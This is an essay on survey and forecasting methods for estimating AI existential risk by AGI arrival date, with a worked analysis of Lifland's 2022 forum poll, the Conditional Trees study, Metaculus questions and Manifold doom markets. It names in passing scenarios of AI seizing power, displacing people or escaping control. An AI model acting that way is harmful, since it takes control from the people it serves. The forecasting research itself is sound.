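The deadline can instead be set a fixed time after arrival, such as twenty years: "If AGI first arrives in 2060, how likely is it that AI causes an existential catastrophe by the end of 2080?" The answers then depend on both how likely a catastrophe is and how soon after arrival it would happen. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 20% chance of eventually causing a catastrophe, whether it arrives in 2035 or 2060. If there is a catastrophe, she expects an early AGI to seize power within a few years and a late one to displace people gradually,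 taking more than twenty years in half of cases. Her answers would be 20% for 2035 and 10% for 2060, which would make it look as if she thinks late AGI is safer.

When respondents are asked whether AI would "ever" cause a catastrophe, their answers don't reflect how soon it would happen. They also have to decide whether a collapse in 2400, in a civilisation that AI systems have run for centuries, counts as caused by AI. An interviewer with room for twice as many questions should ask for both the twenty-year figure and the open-ended one.

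### Keeping the same AGI at every date

The word "AGI" can refer to different things at different arrival dates, even within one questionnaire. If AGI means AI that outperforms human workers, the standard rises as workers get better, and by 2060 workers may have tools that make them far more capable than today's. An AI that outperformed them would be more powerful, and perhaps more dangerous, than one that outperformed workers in 2030. The LEAP panel's AGI question avoids this problem by using human performance in 2025 as the standard.

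If the definition of AGI includes a limit on cost, the most dangerous moment could come years before AGI officially arrives. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) was written for a contest whose definition required AGI to do nearly all valuable tasks "at roughly human cost or less". Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that this is a much higher bar than superhuman AI that is expensive to run, and that cost is irrelevant to a one-off feat such as designing something that kills everyone. A respondent who supposes that AGI arrives in 2060 under this definition might reason that humanity had by then lived with expensive superhuman AI for a decade, and therefore give a low risk.

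This wording avoids both problems: "Suppose that 2060 is the first year in which any AI system, at whatever cost, can do every desk job as well as a typical worker did in 2025." The interviewer should repeat this sentence in every question and change only the year.

### Asking directly, or dividing

An interviewer can ask for the conditional risk directly: "If AGI first arrives in the 2040s, how likely is an AI catastrophe?" Or she can ask for the joint probability, which is the chance that AGI first arrives in the 2040s *and* a catastrophe follows, and divide it by the chance that AGI first arrives then. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but they can produce very different estimates.

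Zhao, Shah and Osherson (2009), in *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability*, first tested this on questions with known answers. They briefly showed 45 students arrays of twenty coloured shapes and asked how likely a random shape was to be red, to be a red square, and to be square assuming that it was red. Direct answers to the last question were off by 8 to 10 percentage points on average. Estimates calculated by dividing the "red square" answer by the "red" answer were off by 20 to 43 points, because the students tended to overestimate combinations such as "red square".

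They then asked 557 people online about pairs of future events, such as humans walking on Mars by 2050 and NASA merging with the European Space Agency by 2030. Each person answered only one question about each pair, so the comparison is between group averages. Direct conditional answers averaged 45%, while division gave 91%. For five of the twelve pairs, division gave an impossible result of more than 100%, because one group rated both events happening as likelier than another group rated one of them. Nobody knows the right answers for these events, but an error of this size would badly distort a risk curve. If someone gives AGI in the 2040s a 20% chance and overstates the joint probability as 10% instead of 5%, her conditional risk would be 50% instead of 25%.

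Zhao and colleagues found that division worked much better when the denominator was the sum of two estimates: the chance that both events happen and the chance that the second happens without the first. The average fell to 50%, close to the direct answers. For AGI, the interviewer would ask for the chance that it arrives in the 2040s and a catastrophe follows, and the chance that it arrives then and no catastrophe follows.

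The second of those questions asks about something not happening, and people handle such questions badly. In *What makes intensional estimates of probabilities inconsistent?*, Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird (2011) asked people for three probabilities that together fixed a fourth, then asked for the fourth. On average, the fourth answer missed the implied value by 16 percentage points when none of the first three questions asked about something not happening, and by 34 points when two or three did.

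Conditional questions also made people less consistent. The average miss was 24 points when none of the first three answers was a conditional probability, 36 when one was, and 59 when all three were. Part of the rise to 59 may come from arithmetic, because calculating the fourth value from three conditionals requires division, which magnifies small errors. But the miss also grew with one conditional, where the calculation requires no division. The experiments had only 18 to 20 participants each, recruited online, and experienced forecasters may well do better.

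These results don't favour division over the direct question. In another of Khemlani and colleagues' experiments, people estimated the chance of each of two events and of both together, then gave a conditional probability directly. The direct answer differed by an average of 49 points from the one their earlier answers implied, close to the 46-point gap that Zhao and colleagues found. The direct question is the better choice, but its answers need checking.

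Other ways of asking may be more accurate still. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six methods for getting people to estimate how closely two quantities are related, and simply asking for a correlation was the most accurate. Werner, Hanea and Morales note that conditional probability was among the worst performers in that work. A correlation would be a poor substitute for a risk curve because it doesn't show the level of risk or any bends in the curve. But an interviewer could also ask whether later arrival would make the risk higher, lower or no different, and then ask about any estimates that contradict the answer.

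*Conditioned assessment* means asking for someone's probability under each of several conditions and combining the answers. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) reports that these combined estimates were more accurate than direct ones, and more stable when people answered the same questionnaire again. This is probably because random errors partly cancel out and the combined answers are less extreme. If a forecaster's answers for each arrival window combine to a different overall probability than she usually gives, her usual estimate may be the one that is wrong.

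### The conditional trees study

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study, tested a way of collecting conditional forecasts about human extinction from AI. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees estimated the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, then named events that would change that estimate a lot. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events, with the risk of extinction at the end of each branch.

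The researchers turned the interviews into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters gave quick judgements on all of them and spent longer on a shortlist. For each event on the shortlist, they estimated how likely it was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. Eleven experts worried about AI answered random selections from the same list. On average, the experts estimated the risk of extinction at about 17%, and the superforecasters estimated it at 0.25%.

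For their main result, McCaslin and colleagues measured how much a forecaster expected the answer to a question to change her estimate of extinction risk, taking into account how likely each answer was. Based on the superforecasters' ratings, the interview-based questions about events by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites (p = 0.025). For questions about 2050 to 2070 the ratio was eleven, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. There were very few raters, and the study tested whether the questions matter to forecasters, not whether their conditional forecasts are accurate. McCaslin and colleagues say they don't know whether people are accurate at such forecasts.

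The survey's safeguards are more useful here than its result. Forecasters often began with impossible answers, so the survey software checked every answer. The probability of an event multiplied by the extinction risk if it happens can't exceed the overall extinction risk. For example, a forecaster who gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving in the 2030s, and extinction a 30% chance if it does, must put the overall risk at 12% or more.

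In a later survey, seven of the superforecasters considered all sixteen combinations of four events happening or not happening. They estimated the probability of each combination and the extinction risk if it occurred, with the sixteen probabilities adding up to 100%. The spreadsheet showed them the total extinction risk their answers implied. This format suits arrival windows well, because AGI can first arrive in only one of them.

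Two of the seven had raised their overall estimates since the main survey, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that either events in the intervening months or the exercise itself could have caused the increases. If thinking through scenarios changes people's overall estimates, a survey should ask for those estimates both before and after.

Forecasters in the study were asked about extinction risk if machines reached parity with human intelligence before 2040, but not about risk at several arrival dates. On average, the superforecasters' estimates were unchanged under this condition, while those of the four experts who answered were 1.4 times as high. That increase doesn't necessarily mean the experts think early AGI is more dangerous, because the condition also rules out futures without AGI. Someone who thinks AGI is equally dangerous whenever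 it arrives, and gives it a 71% chance of arriving by 2100, would also multiply her estimate by 1/0.71, or 1.4.

### Dates the respondent thinks almost impossible

If a forecaster gives advanced AI no chance of arriving in a given window, her conditional risk for that window can't be calculated by division, because the denominator is zero. Fisher and Wolfe discuss this as a problem specific to checking conditional probabilities. When the chance is tiny, she can still answer a direct question about the conditional risk, but it's hard to know how much to trust her answer.

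Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4%. If they were asked how likely it would be to cause a catastrophe, changing their answer from 5% to 95% would add less than 0.4 percentage points to their overall risk, so comparing the answer with their total would reveal almost nothing. They would also have to imagine a world on its way to AGI by 2043, which in their forecast builds chip factories and power plants far faster than today's and has higher risks of war and engineered pandemics.

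One answer of this kind can also dominate a group average. McCaslin and colleagues asked superforecasters about AI systems shutting large numbers of people out of bank accounts, elections or the internet by 2030. One respondent gave this a 0.5% chance, but said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, a hundredfold increase. The other seven barely changed their estimates on average, but the average increase for the whole group was still thirteenfold.

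One solution is to ask for arrival odds first and follow up on very low ones: "You gave AGI before 2030 a 1% chance. If it did arrive by then, what would most likely have happened? In that case, how likely would a catastrophe be?" The same follow-up suits people who expect AGI next year and have to imagine it arriving in 2070. Letting respondents skip these windows is riskier, because people with long timelines would skip the early ones and people with short timelines the late ones. The group's risk estimates could then differ between early and late windows only because different people answered.

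### What else may change with the date

Respondents draw conclusions from a supposition even when they aren't asked to. For one question in the conditional trees study, forecasters had to suppose that by 2070 no AI system would be both highly capable and aligned (reliably doing what people want). This could be true either because advanced AI was out of control or because nobody had built any. The experts raised their extinction estimates by half on average, while the superforecasters lowered theirs by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters may have taken the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that there was no AGI at all.

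To pose the evidential supposition, an interviewer can ask: "Suppose you learn that AGI first arrives in 2060. Revise your other beliefs in light of this." The answer measures how dangerous the respondent thinks worlds with AGI first arriving in 2060 are, whatever the reason for that date. To pose the causal supposition, the interviewer has to give a reason for the date and hold everything else fixed: "Suppose AGI was on course for 2035, but an earthquake destroys the main chip factories and delays it until 2045. Assume nothing else changes except as a result of the delay." The answer measures the effect of that particular delay. If the wording doesn't make clear which supposition is meant, the answers will be a mixture of the two.

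### Individual curves and group medians

Many surveys publish only the median answer to each question. The median respondent for an early date may be a different person from the median respondent for a late one, so the group's curve can slope the opposite way from most of its members'. Three invented respondents are enough to show this:

| | AGI in the 2030s | AGI in the 2060s | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
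| Lena | 30% | 5% | −25 |
| Omar | 20% | 22% | +2 |
| Tess | 10% | 12% | +2 |
| Median | 20% | 12% | +2 |

The median risk is eight points lower for the later window, though two of the three respondents think later AGI is more dangerous. The median of the individual changes, in the last column, is a rise of two points. A survey should therefore report every respondent's pair of answers, or at least include a sentence such as "One respondent gave the later window a lower risk and two gave it a higher one; the median change was +2 points."

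### A model set of questions

The following five questions would show how a person's estimate of the risk changes with AGI's arrival date, and would allow a check against her overall estimate. The interviewer first reads out fixed definitions of AGI and existential catastrophe. None of the questions sets a deadline for the catastrophe, so that the answers can be combined.

1. "How likely is it that AI will ever cause an existential catastrophe?"
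2. "When will AGI first arrive? Divide 100% between these answers: before 2030, 2030–2039, 2040–2059, 2060–2099, 2100 or later, and never."
3. "For each of those answers in turn, suppose you learn that it is correct, and let this change your view of anything else it bears on. How likely is it then that AI ever causes an existential catastrophe?" (For "never", this means AI that falls short of AGI.)
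4. "Your answers to questions 2 and 3 imply a total of X%, and your answer to question 1 was Y%. Would you like to change any of them?"
5. "Suppose AGI was on course for 2035 and an accident delayed it until 2045, with nothing else different except through the delay. What would the risk be without the accident, and what would it be with it?"

Suppose that Nadia answers 15% to the first question and then gives these figures:

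| AGI first arrives | Odds | Conditional risk | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 10% | 40% | 4.0% |
| 2030–2039 | 30% | 30% | 9.0% |
| 2040–2059 | 25% | 20% | 5.0% |
| 2060–2099 | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |
| 2100 or later | 10% | 10% | 1.0% |
| Never | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Total | 100% | | 20.6% |

Her other answers imply a total of about 21%, six percentage points above her first answer. She could raise the first answer or lower some of the others. Only she can judge which is wrong, though the 1996 research gives her some reason to prefer 21%. If her first answer had been 8%, her answers for the 2030s alone would have contradicted it.

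Even if she settles on 21% throughout, her curve could be wrong, because many curves produce the same total. The interviewer can test the slope by asking question 3 again a few weeks later, with the windows in a different order.

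## A 2022 poll of named forecasters

In September 2022, the forecaster Eli Lifland posted a poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, and on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of argument about AI risk. The poll shows each respondent's name beside their answers, so anyone can trace individual risk curves. Lifland wrote in *Forecasting thread* (elifland, 2022) that he knew of no earlier survey that had asked how AI risk varies with when advanced AI arrives.

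The poll asked whether there would be an AI-caused existential catastrophe if AGI arrived by the start of 2025, between 2025 and 2030, between 2030 and 2040, between 2040 and 2060, or after 2060. Respondents chose a whole-number probability from 1% to 99% for each period. None of the questions set a deadline for the catastrophe, so a late AGI had as much time to cause one as an early AGI. In October 2022, the forecasting site Metaculus opened a similar set of questions, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022).

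### Individual answers

Lifland linked to the median answer for each question but did not publish a person-by-person comparison. The counts and calculations below are new and use the answers listed beside each name.

Forty-five people answered at least one question, and 31 answered all five. Two of them seem to have voted twice, because both forums displayed the same poll. Daniel Kokotajlo said in the thread that he had done this by mistake, and the accounts Sharmake and Sharmake Farah probably belong to one person. The table counts each of the two people once and uses the Sharmake account's answers for the second.

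The table includes the 37 people who gave estimates for both 2025–2030 and after 2060, and the last column shows the difference between those two estimates. The period before 2025 is a poor starting point because it had little more than two years left at the time of the poll and four of the 37 skipped it.

| Name | By 2025 | 2025–2030 | 2030–2040 | 2040–2060 | After 2060 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
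| Self_Optimization | 99% | 98% | 90% | 70% | 25% | −73 |
| MinusGix | 95% | 85% | 65% | 35% | 20% | −65 |
| HjalmarWijk | 92% | 88% | 70% | 45% | 25% | −63 |
| peterbarnett | 87% | 95% | 75% | 43% | 34% | −61 |
| Sharmake | 99% | 99% | 82% | 60% | 40% | −59 |
| tamera | 75% | 67% | 50% | 20% | 10% | −57 |
| Primer | 95% | 96% | 92% | 84% | 41% | −55 |
| aog | 82% | 68% | 47% | 25% | 15% | −53 |
| Kakili | 50% | 60% | 26% | 15% | 9% | −51 |
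| Morpheus | 91% | 85% | 63% | 46% | 35% | −50 |
| joshuatanderson | 92% | 90% | 81% | 44% | 40% | −50 |
| Raphaël Lévy | 99% | 99% | 75% | 50% | 50% | −49 |
| Miranda_Zhang | 90% | 82% | 72% | 50% | 36% | −46 |
| iamthouthouarti | 75% | 55% | 40% | 25% | 10% | −45 |
| Jide | 95% | 90% | 75% | 50% | 45% | −45 |
| KyleGracey | 99% | 95% | 80% | 60% | 50% | −45 |
| Vivek | 84% | 75% | 65% | 47% | 34% | −41 |
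| Daniel Kokotajlo | 95% | 90% | 75% | 50% | 50% | −40 |
| Thomas Kwa | 78% | 63% | 53% | 43% | 25% | −38 |
| Jaime Sevilla | 78% | 75% | 60% | 53% | 40% | −35 |
| Lukas Finnveden | 80% | 50% | – | 25% | 20% | −30 |
| Will Aldred | 90% | 83% | 75% | 67% | 55% | −28 |
| Ian McKenzie | – | 79% | 65% | 59% | 52% | −27 |
| Richard Korzekwa | 59% | 39% | 27% | 18% | 14% | −25 |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 73% | 53% | 41% | 30% | 28% | −25 |
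| Quadratic Reciprocity | 85% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 45% | −25 |
| Mckiev | 87% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 53% | −21 |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 60% | 55% | 50% | 45% | −15 |
| Benjamin Rachbach | 60% | 55% | 52% | 47% | 45% | −10 |
| Conor Sullivan | 20% | 15% | 10% | 8% | 5% | −10 |
| Katja Grace | – | 12% | 11% | 8% | 4% | −8 |
| weeatquince | – | 12% | 8% | 4% | 5% | −7 |
| Quintin Pope | 7% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% | −2 |
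| Joel Becker | – | 10% | 10% | 9% | 9% | −1 |
| nil | 3% | 3% | 3% | 2% | 2% | −1 |
| matthew.vandermerwe | 28% | 36% | – | – | 63% | +27 |
| sbowman | 25% | 18% | 15% | 35% | 45% | +27 |

Thirty-five of the 37 forecasters gave a lower risk for arrival after 2060 than for arrival in 2025–2030, though for three of them the difference was only one or two percentage points. The other two gave a higher risk. The median estimate fell from 70% to 34%, and the median individual change was a drop of 38 points. In this group, the medians describe what most members think. Twenty-seven people thought a catastrophe more likely than not if AGI arrived in the late 2020s, and only four thought so if it arrived after 2060.

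If each person's estimate had been equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of at least 35 estimates falling would have been about one in 200 million. That calculation assumes people answered independently, but they could see one another's answers. The result rules out random clicking as the explanation, but it doesn't show that 35 people reached the same view separately.

Leaving out the eight people with missing answers makes little difference to the result. Six of them answered at least two questions, and all six gave a lower number for the latest period they answered than for the earliest. One of the six, Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, gave 92%, 92%, 89% and 87% for the first four periods and no answer for the last. He came closest in the poll to giving the same high estimate for every period, but a comparison that requires an answer for "after 2060" excludes him.

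### Shapes of the curves

For assumed arrival dates from 2025–2030 onwards, 34 of the 37 forecasters never gave a later period a higher risk than an earlier one. Among the 35 who answered for all four periods, the median risk was 74% for 2025–2030, 60% for the 2030s, 45% for 2040–2060 and 34% after that. The median drop in individual forecasters' estimates was ten percentage points between the first and second periods, eleven between the second and third, and seven between the third and fourth. The second drop was spread over many more years than the first, so the fall per year was steepest early on.

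The forecasters' estimates decline in different patterns. Lifland's drops five points from each of the five periods to the next. Kokotajlo's falls from 95% to 50% by 2040–2060 and then stays level. He said he was far less confident in his late estimates, which came out higher than he expected once he imagined how AGI might arrive that late. Most of the decline in AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate comes early, with a drop of 20 points between the first two periods and only two between the last two.

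Primer's estimates also fall as the assumed arrival date gets later, but in almost the opposite pattern to Greenblatt's. They stay above 80% for every arrival date before 2060 and then halve to 41%. By Primer's estimates, AGI arriving in 2050 instead of 2028 would reduce the risk only a little, while by Greenblatt's, that delay would bring most of the reduction.

The two people whose estimates rose also showed different patterns. sbowman's estimates form a U, with a low of 15% for the 2030s and a high of 45% for arrivals after 2060. matthew.vandermerwe went from 28% to 36% to 63% but skipped both middle periods, so his estimates could rise steadily or dip in between. Neither explained their estimates in the thread. Either could have misread a question, but sbowman would have had to do so more than once to produce a U by accident.

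The forecasters Quintin Pope, Joel Becker and nil gave nearly the same low risk for every period. It's hard to know how much this means, because a scale of whole percentages leaves someone who starts at 3% almost no room to express a decline. A fall from 3.4% to 1.6% would appear as a fall from 3% to 2%, which is what nil recorded.

### Points, ratios and odds

How much a forecaster's estimate changes with the arrival date depends on whether the change is measured in percentage points or as a share of the starting estimate. Katja Grace, a researcher who has run large surveys of AI experts, gave estimates that fell from 12% to 4%. Her drop of eight percentage points was a fifth of Kokotajlo's forty, but it was two thirds of her starting estimate, compared with less than half for Kokotajlo.

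A third comparison uses odds, which are the probability of catastrophe divided by the probability of no catastrophe. Kokotajlo's odds fell from 9 (a probability of 90%) to 1 (50%), a factor of nine. Grace's fell from about 0.136 to 0.042, a factor of 3.3.

| | Risk, 2025–2030 → after 2060 | Fall in points | Late risk as a share of early risk | Factor by which odds fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 90% → 50% | 40 | 56% | 9.0 |
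| Ryan Greenblatt | 53% → 28% | 25 | 53% | 2.9 |
| Eli Lifland | 60% → 45% | 15 | 75% | 1.8 |
| Katja Grace | 12% → 4% | 8 | 33% | 3.3 |
| Joel Becker | 10% → 9% | 1 | 90% | 1.1 |
| Median of the 37 | | 38 | 44% | 5.1 |

The last three columns measure slightly different things. Points measure how much more likely a good outcome becomes, which matters to someone weighing the downsides of slower AI progress, if slower progress has the effect the curve suggests. The ratio measures what share of the danger goes away. Twenty-one people at least halved their estimates, including Grace and Conor Sullivan, whose drops of eight and ten points look small in the full table.

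However, a ratio of risks treats the two ends of the scale differently. Falls from 98% to 49% and from 2% to 1% both halve the risk, but the first turns near-certain disaster into an even chance, while the second changes very little. Odds avoid this problem because they change by the same factor whether someone counts catastrophes or escapes. The change in odds also shows how strongly a person treats the arrival date as evidence about the outcome. By this measure, Grace gives the date more weight than Lifland does, although her estimate moved by only about half as many percentage points.

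Changes in odds are very sensitive to the exact value of answers near 100%, which is a drawback in this poll. The scale stopped at 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, so Raphaël Lévy's move from 99% to 50% counts as a factor of 99. If he meant 99.9%, the factor would be about a thousand, though the fall in percentage points would hardly change. The median factor of 5.1 doesn't depend on such extreme answers, but an average would.

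The increases in the two rising curves are substantial by any of these measures. sbowman's odds of catastrophe rose by a factor of 3.7 and matthew.vandermerwe's by a factor of 3.0. Both forecasters' estimates therefore depend more on the arrival date than Lifland's do, and they change in the opposite direction.

### Lifland's check against his overall estimate

Lifland also gave his own arrival odds and put his overall chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 50%. He expected later arrival to help mainly by buying time for technical safety research. He then checked that his five conditional risks were consistent with his total:

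| AGI arrives | Arrival odds | Conditional risk | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.80% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.40% |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.50% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.10% |
| Total | 100% | | 50.45% |

The sum is correct and matches his stated estimate. But his odds add up to 100% without a separate entry for AGI never arriving, so the 38% for "after 2060" must include any chance of that. If he had moved ten of those 38 percentage points to "never", and thought AI short of AGI was harmless, his total would have been about 46%. That is still close to 50%, given that he described his numbers as a very rough translation of his intuitions.

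As with Nadia's invented figures, a matching total doesn't confirm how risk changes with the arrival date. With the same arrival odds, conditional risks of 45%, 47%, 49%, 51% and 52%, in the same order, would give 50.44%, but someone with those numbers would believe that later AGI is more dangerous.

The years before 2025 have passed, so the highest value left on his curve is 60%. If he had kept that curve and become certain that AGI would arrive before 2030, his overall risk estimate would have risen by only about ten percentage points.

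The other respondents' overall estimates can't be calculated this way because the poll didn't ask for arrival odds. But if we apply Lifland's odds to their answers, Greenblatt's falling curve gives a total of 35% and sbowman's U-shaped curve gives 32%. Someone who asked the two of them only for an overall probability could easily conclude that they agreed.

Suppose that news about AI progress then led both to expect AGI much sooner, with a 50% chance of arrival in 2025–2030, 30% in the 2030s, 15% in 2040–2060 and 5% later. If neither changed their conditional risks, Greenblatt's total would rise to 45% and sbowman's would fall to 21%.

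### Differences between people

Respondents' estimates for the same arrival period differed from one another about as much as a typical respondent's estimates differed between early and late arrival. For arrival in 2025–2030, the middle half of the 37 estimates runs from 50% to 88%, a spread of 38 points. The median respondent's drop from that period to arrival after 2060 is also 38 points. For arrival after 2060, the middle half runs from 14% to 45%, a spread of 31 points.

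The extremes are much further apart, at 3% and 99% for arrival in the late 2020s. The 3% came from the forecaster nil and is lower than anyone else's estimate for arrival after 2060. Will Aldred gave 55% for arrival after 2060, which is higher than eleven of the others' estimates for the late 2020s. These forecasters would therefore still disagree widely if they learned when AGI would arrive, even though nearly all of them think the date matters.

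Large falls in percentage points came from people who started with high estimates. All 28 who gave 50% or more for 2025–2030 lowered their estimates by at least ten points for the latest period. Six people started at 15% or below and ended lower, but none of them fell by more than ten points, partly because most had little room to fall further. The 38-point median comes from a group in which most people considered early AGI very dangerous, so it would overstate the change in a group of people like Grace or Becker.

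The accidental double votes give a little evidence on how stable one person's answers are. Kokotajlo gave the same five numbers both times, although he may have remembered them. The two Sharmake accounts agree on 99% for the first two periods, then differ by seven points, two points and, for arrival after 2060, nineteen points (40% and 21%). If both belong to the same person, an estimate for late arrival can shift considerably between votes. Both accounts' estimates fell from 99% by far more than nineteen points, so the direction of the change is much more reliable than its exact size.

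### Who answered, and under what conditions

The respondents were volunteers from two forums where many people already worried about AI. McAleese cites one expert survey in which the average estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe was 18%, and another in which the median expert gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The poll's median was 34% even for the most distant period. Its risk estimates are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believed at the time.

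Selection may also have biased the slope. Lifland's post called the effect of timelines on risk an extremely important parameter, and people who thought the arrival date irrelevant had less reason to fill in five scales. The five questions also appeared together in date order, which made it easier to give consistent answers but may have suggested that each answer should be different.

Respondents could see other people's answers before giving their own. Lifland posted his own falling estimates, with reasons, four minutes after opening the thread. Ought, the research organisation that built the voting feature with LessWrong, designed it to show other people's predictions when a reader hovered over the scale. After the feature launched in 2020, one user reported getting "heavily anchored" by the existing answers, and another worried about the effect of showing names. LessWrong offered a setting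 that hides other answers until a person has voted, but readers had to turn it on. In the comments on a later poll, *2025 Prediction Thread* (habryka, 2024), a developer had to point out the setting to an experienced user.

Anchoring probably didn't determine the levels of risk, since estimates for a single period ranged from 3% to 99%. Most people didn't copy Lifland's slope either, since 27 of them gave steeper falls than his fifteen points. But the direction of the curve is easier to pick up from others than its exact height, so a poll with hidden answers might well have found more flat or rising curves.

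The questions also did not define AGI. Roddy MacSween asked in the comments which definition to use, and the thread contains no answer. When another reader asked whether misaligned AGI would always cause an existential catastrophe, Lifland replied that the first such system might not be enough, especially on a weak definition of AGI. The gap between nil's and Raphaël Lévy's estimates could therefore be partly because they imagined different systems. The missing definition matters less when comparing one person's answers across periods, provided that person had the same kind of system in mind each time.

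Respondents received no reward for accuracy and no penalty for careless answers. They could also change their answers later, and the feature displayed each person's latest prediction, so a few of the numbers may date from after September 2022.

Most of the poll's estimates presumably predate the release of ChatGPT that November. When Greenblatt and the other respondents considered AGI in the 2030s, they were assuming eight to eighteen more years to prepare. Four of those years have now passed, and the respondents have seen how AI companies and governments used them. A respondent who thinks that time was wasted could now assign a higher risk to AGI in the 2030s than in 2022, while still believing as firmly as before that a later arrival would be safer.

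## Forecasting platforms and the difficulty of scoring answers

Lifland's respondents had nothing to gain from being right. Forecasting platforms normally reward accuracy by scoring forecasts or paying out bets once the outcome is known. In October 2022, a version of his questions appeared on Metaculus, where forecasters earn points and a public track record. These rewards work badly for questions about human extinction, and scoring can hardly test a risk curve.

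### The Metaculus figures

The Metaculus question group covers existential risk from AGI for five arrival periods. On 14 November 2025, Metaculus showed forecasts of 50% for arrival between October 2022 and the end of 2024, 50% for 2025–2029, 28% for the 2030s, 16% for 2040–2059 and 15% for 2060–2099.

The last three figures are less than half the medians in Lifland's poll for similar periods, which were 60%, 45% and 34%. But they fall by about the same proportion from the 2030s to the last period, 46% on Metaculus and 43% in the poll.

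The two 50% figures may not be real forecasts. The page printed all five numbers under the heading "My Prediction" and gave no count of forecasters, so 50% could be a median or just the midpoint of a scale that few people had moved. The other three figures can't be midpoints. If the 50% for 2025–2029 is a real median, the estimated risk falls by 22 points between the late 2020s and the 2030s, more than twice the median individual drop in the poll. That is possible, but it is safer to start the curve in the 2030s. From there, the estimate falls by 13 points, 12 of them between the 2030s and 2040–2059.

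The questions are due to resolve in January 2125, but that deadline probably explains little of that fall. Even if a catastrophe has to happen by then to count, AGI that arrived in 2059 would still have 65 years to cause one, though AGI that arrived in 2099 would have only 25.

The figures are also hard to reconcile with others on the same site. A Metaculus question by jzima (2017) has stood at 1% for human extinction by 2100, and one by will_aldred (2024) at 2% for humans being extinct five years after AGI. If the forecasters who gave the arrival-date figures put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 80%, as the median LEAP expert did, their overall risk would be at least 12%, because their lowest conditional risk is 15%. The 12% and the 1% could both be right, since existential catastrophe includes more than extinction and some catastrophes could come after 2100, but then at most about one in twelve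 of these catastrophes could be an extinction before 2100. More likely, different people answered the different questions and nobody had a reason to make the answers consistent.

A commenter on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, noticed a similar clash. The commenter multiplied five Metaculus forecasts, running from the arrival of weak AGI to human extinction, and got a 3.6% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within the decade. Metaculus's forecast for extinction from any cause by 2100 was only 1.4% at the time, though it should have been at least as high as the figure for the decade. The commenter admitted that the five questions didn't fit together exactly and that the multiplication treated them as independent.

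### "Doom if AGI by 2040?"

Manifold also has a market called "Doom if AGI by 2040?". Manifold listed its price as 45% in March 2025, and a list of related questions beside another market, *What will be the median p(doom) of AI researchers after AGI is reached?*, also showed 45% in April 2026. It would be odd for the price in a busy market to stay the same for thirteen months while AI advanced so much, though it could have moved and come back.

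The doom market's title leaves unclear what happens if AGI doesn't arrive by 2040, and this affects what the 45% means. Manifold's *Aging cured by 2040 if AGI by 2030?*, which had 23 traders and a price of 19%, had written rules that paid YES only if AGI arrived by 2030 and aging was cured by 2040. A trader pointed out that this was "AND, not IF", and that a true conditional market would cancel all bets if AGI didn't arrive in time. If the doom market has the same flaw, its 45% is a joint probability. Someone who gave AGI by 2040 a 75% chance would then have to put the conditional risk at 60% to agree with the price.

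Prices in small markets can also stay inconsistent with each other. In Manifold's *What will be true about AGI and longevity in 2040?*, 42 traders left the probability that nobody develops AGI at 24% and the probability that AGI is used in longevity research without significant advances at 82%. These outcomes are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities should add up to at most 100%, but they add up to 106%.

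### What a bet on catastrophe pays

Suppose the doom market is a true conditional market, in which each winning share pays 100 mana and traders get their stakes back if AGI doesn't arrive by 2040. Marta, an invented trader, sees a 50% chance of no AGI by then, a 30% chance of AGI without a catastrophe and a 20% chance of AGI with one. Her estimate of the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2040 is therefore 20/50, or 40%. Prices of 40 mana for YES and 60 for NO would match that estimate.

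| Outcome | Marta's probability | Profit on YES, bought for 40 | Profit on NO, bought for 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI by 2040 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| AGI, no catastrophe | 30% | −40 | +40 |
| AGI, then catastrophe | 20% | +60 | −60 |
| Average profit if she can spend mana after a catastrophe | | 0 | 0 |
| Average profit if she is dead after a catastrophe | | −12 | +12 |

In an ordinary market, Marta would have no reason to trade at this price. But if the catastrophe kills everyone, neither the 60 mana she would win on YES nor the 60 she would lose on NO matters to her. In every outcome she survives, YES loses. Even if the price of YES fell to 10, NO would still bring her an average profit of 3. A market full of people who agreed with Marta and cared only about mana would therefore push the price far below 40, towards zero.

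Traders in a market on human extinction can collect their winnings only if humanity survives, so they have a reason to bet on survival whatever they believe about the danger. The LessWrong user scrooge mcduck argues that this ruins questions such as "Will AI wipe out humanity by 2040?", and that their prices behave more like opinion polls. A reply to Kendiukhov, in *AI Doom Markets*, makes the same point about a set of markets on how AI might kill everyone, calling them "mana-weighted polls" because traders with larger balances count for more.

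Traders can profit from YES in a few ways. Someone who buys at 40 can sell at 60 after an alarming incident and spend the proceeds long before 2040. The chance to resell keeps the price above zero, but it rewards traders for predicting how frightened others will be. YES holders might also survive some catastrophes. The rules of Manifold's market on extinction by 2030 count only biological humans, and the commenter with the five forecasts noted that YES holders could therefore collect if everyone had been uploaded to computers. A permanent loss of control to AI might leave billions of people alive too, though winning mana would probably matter little to them.

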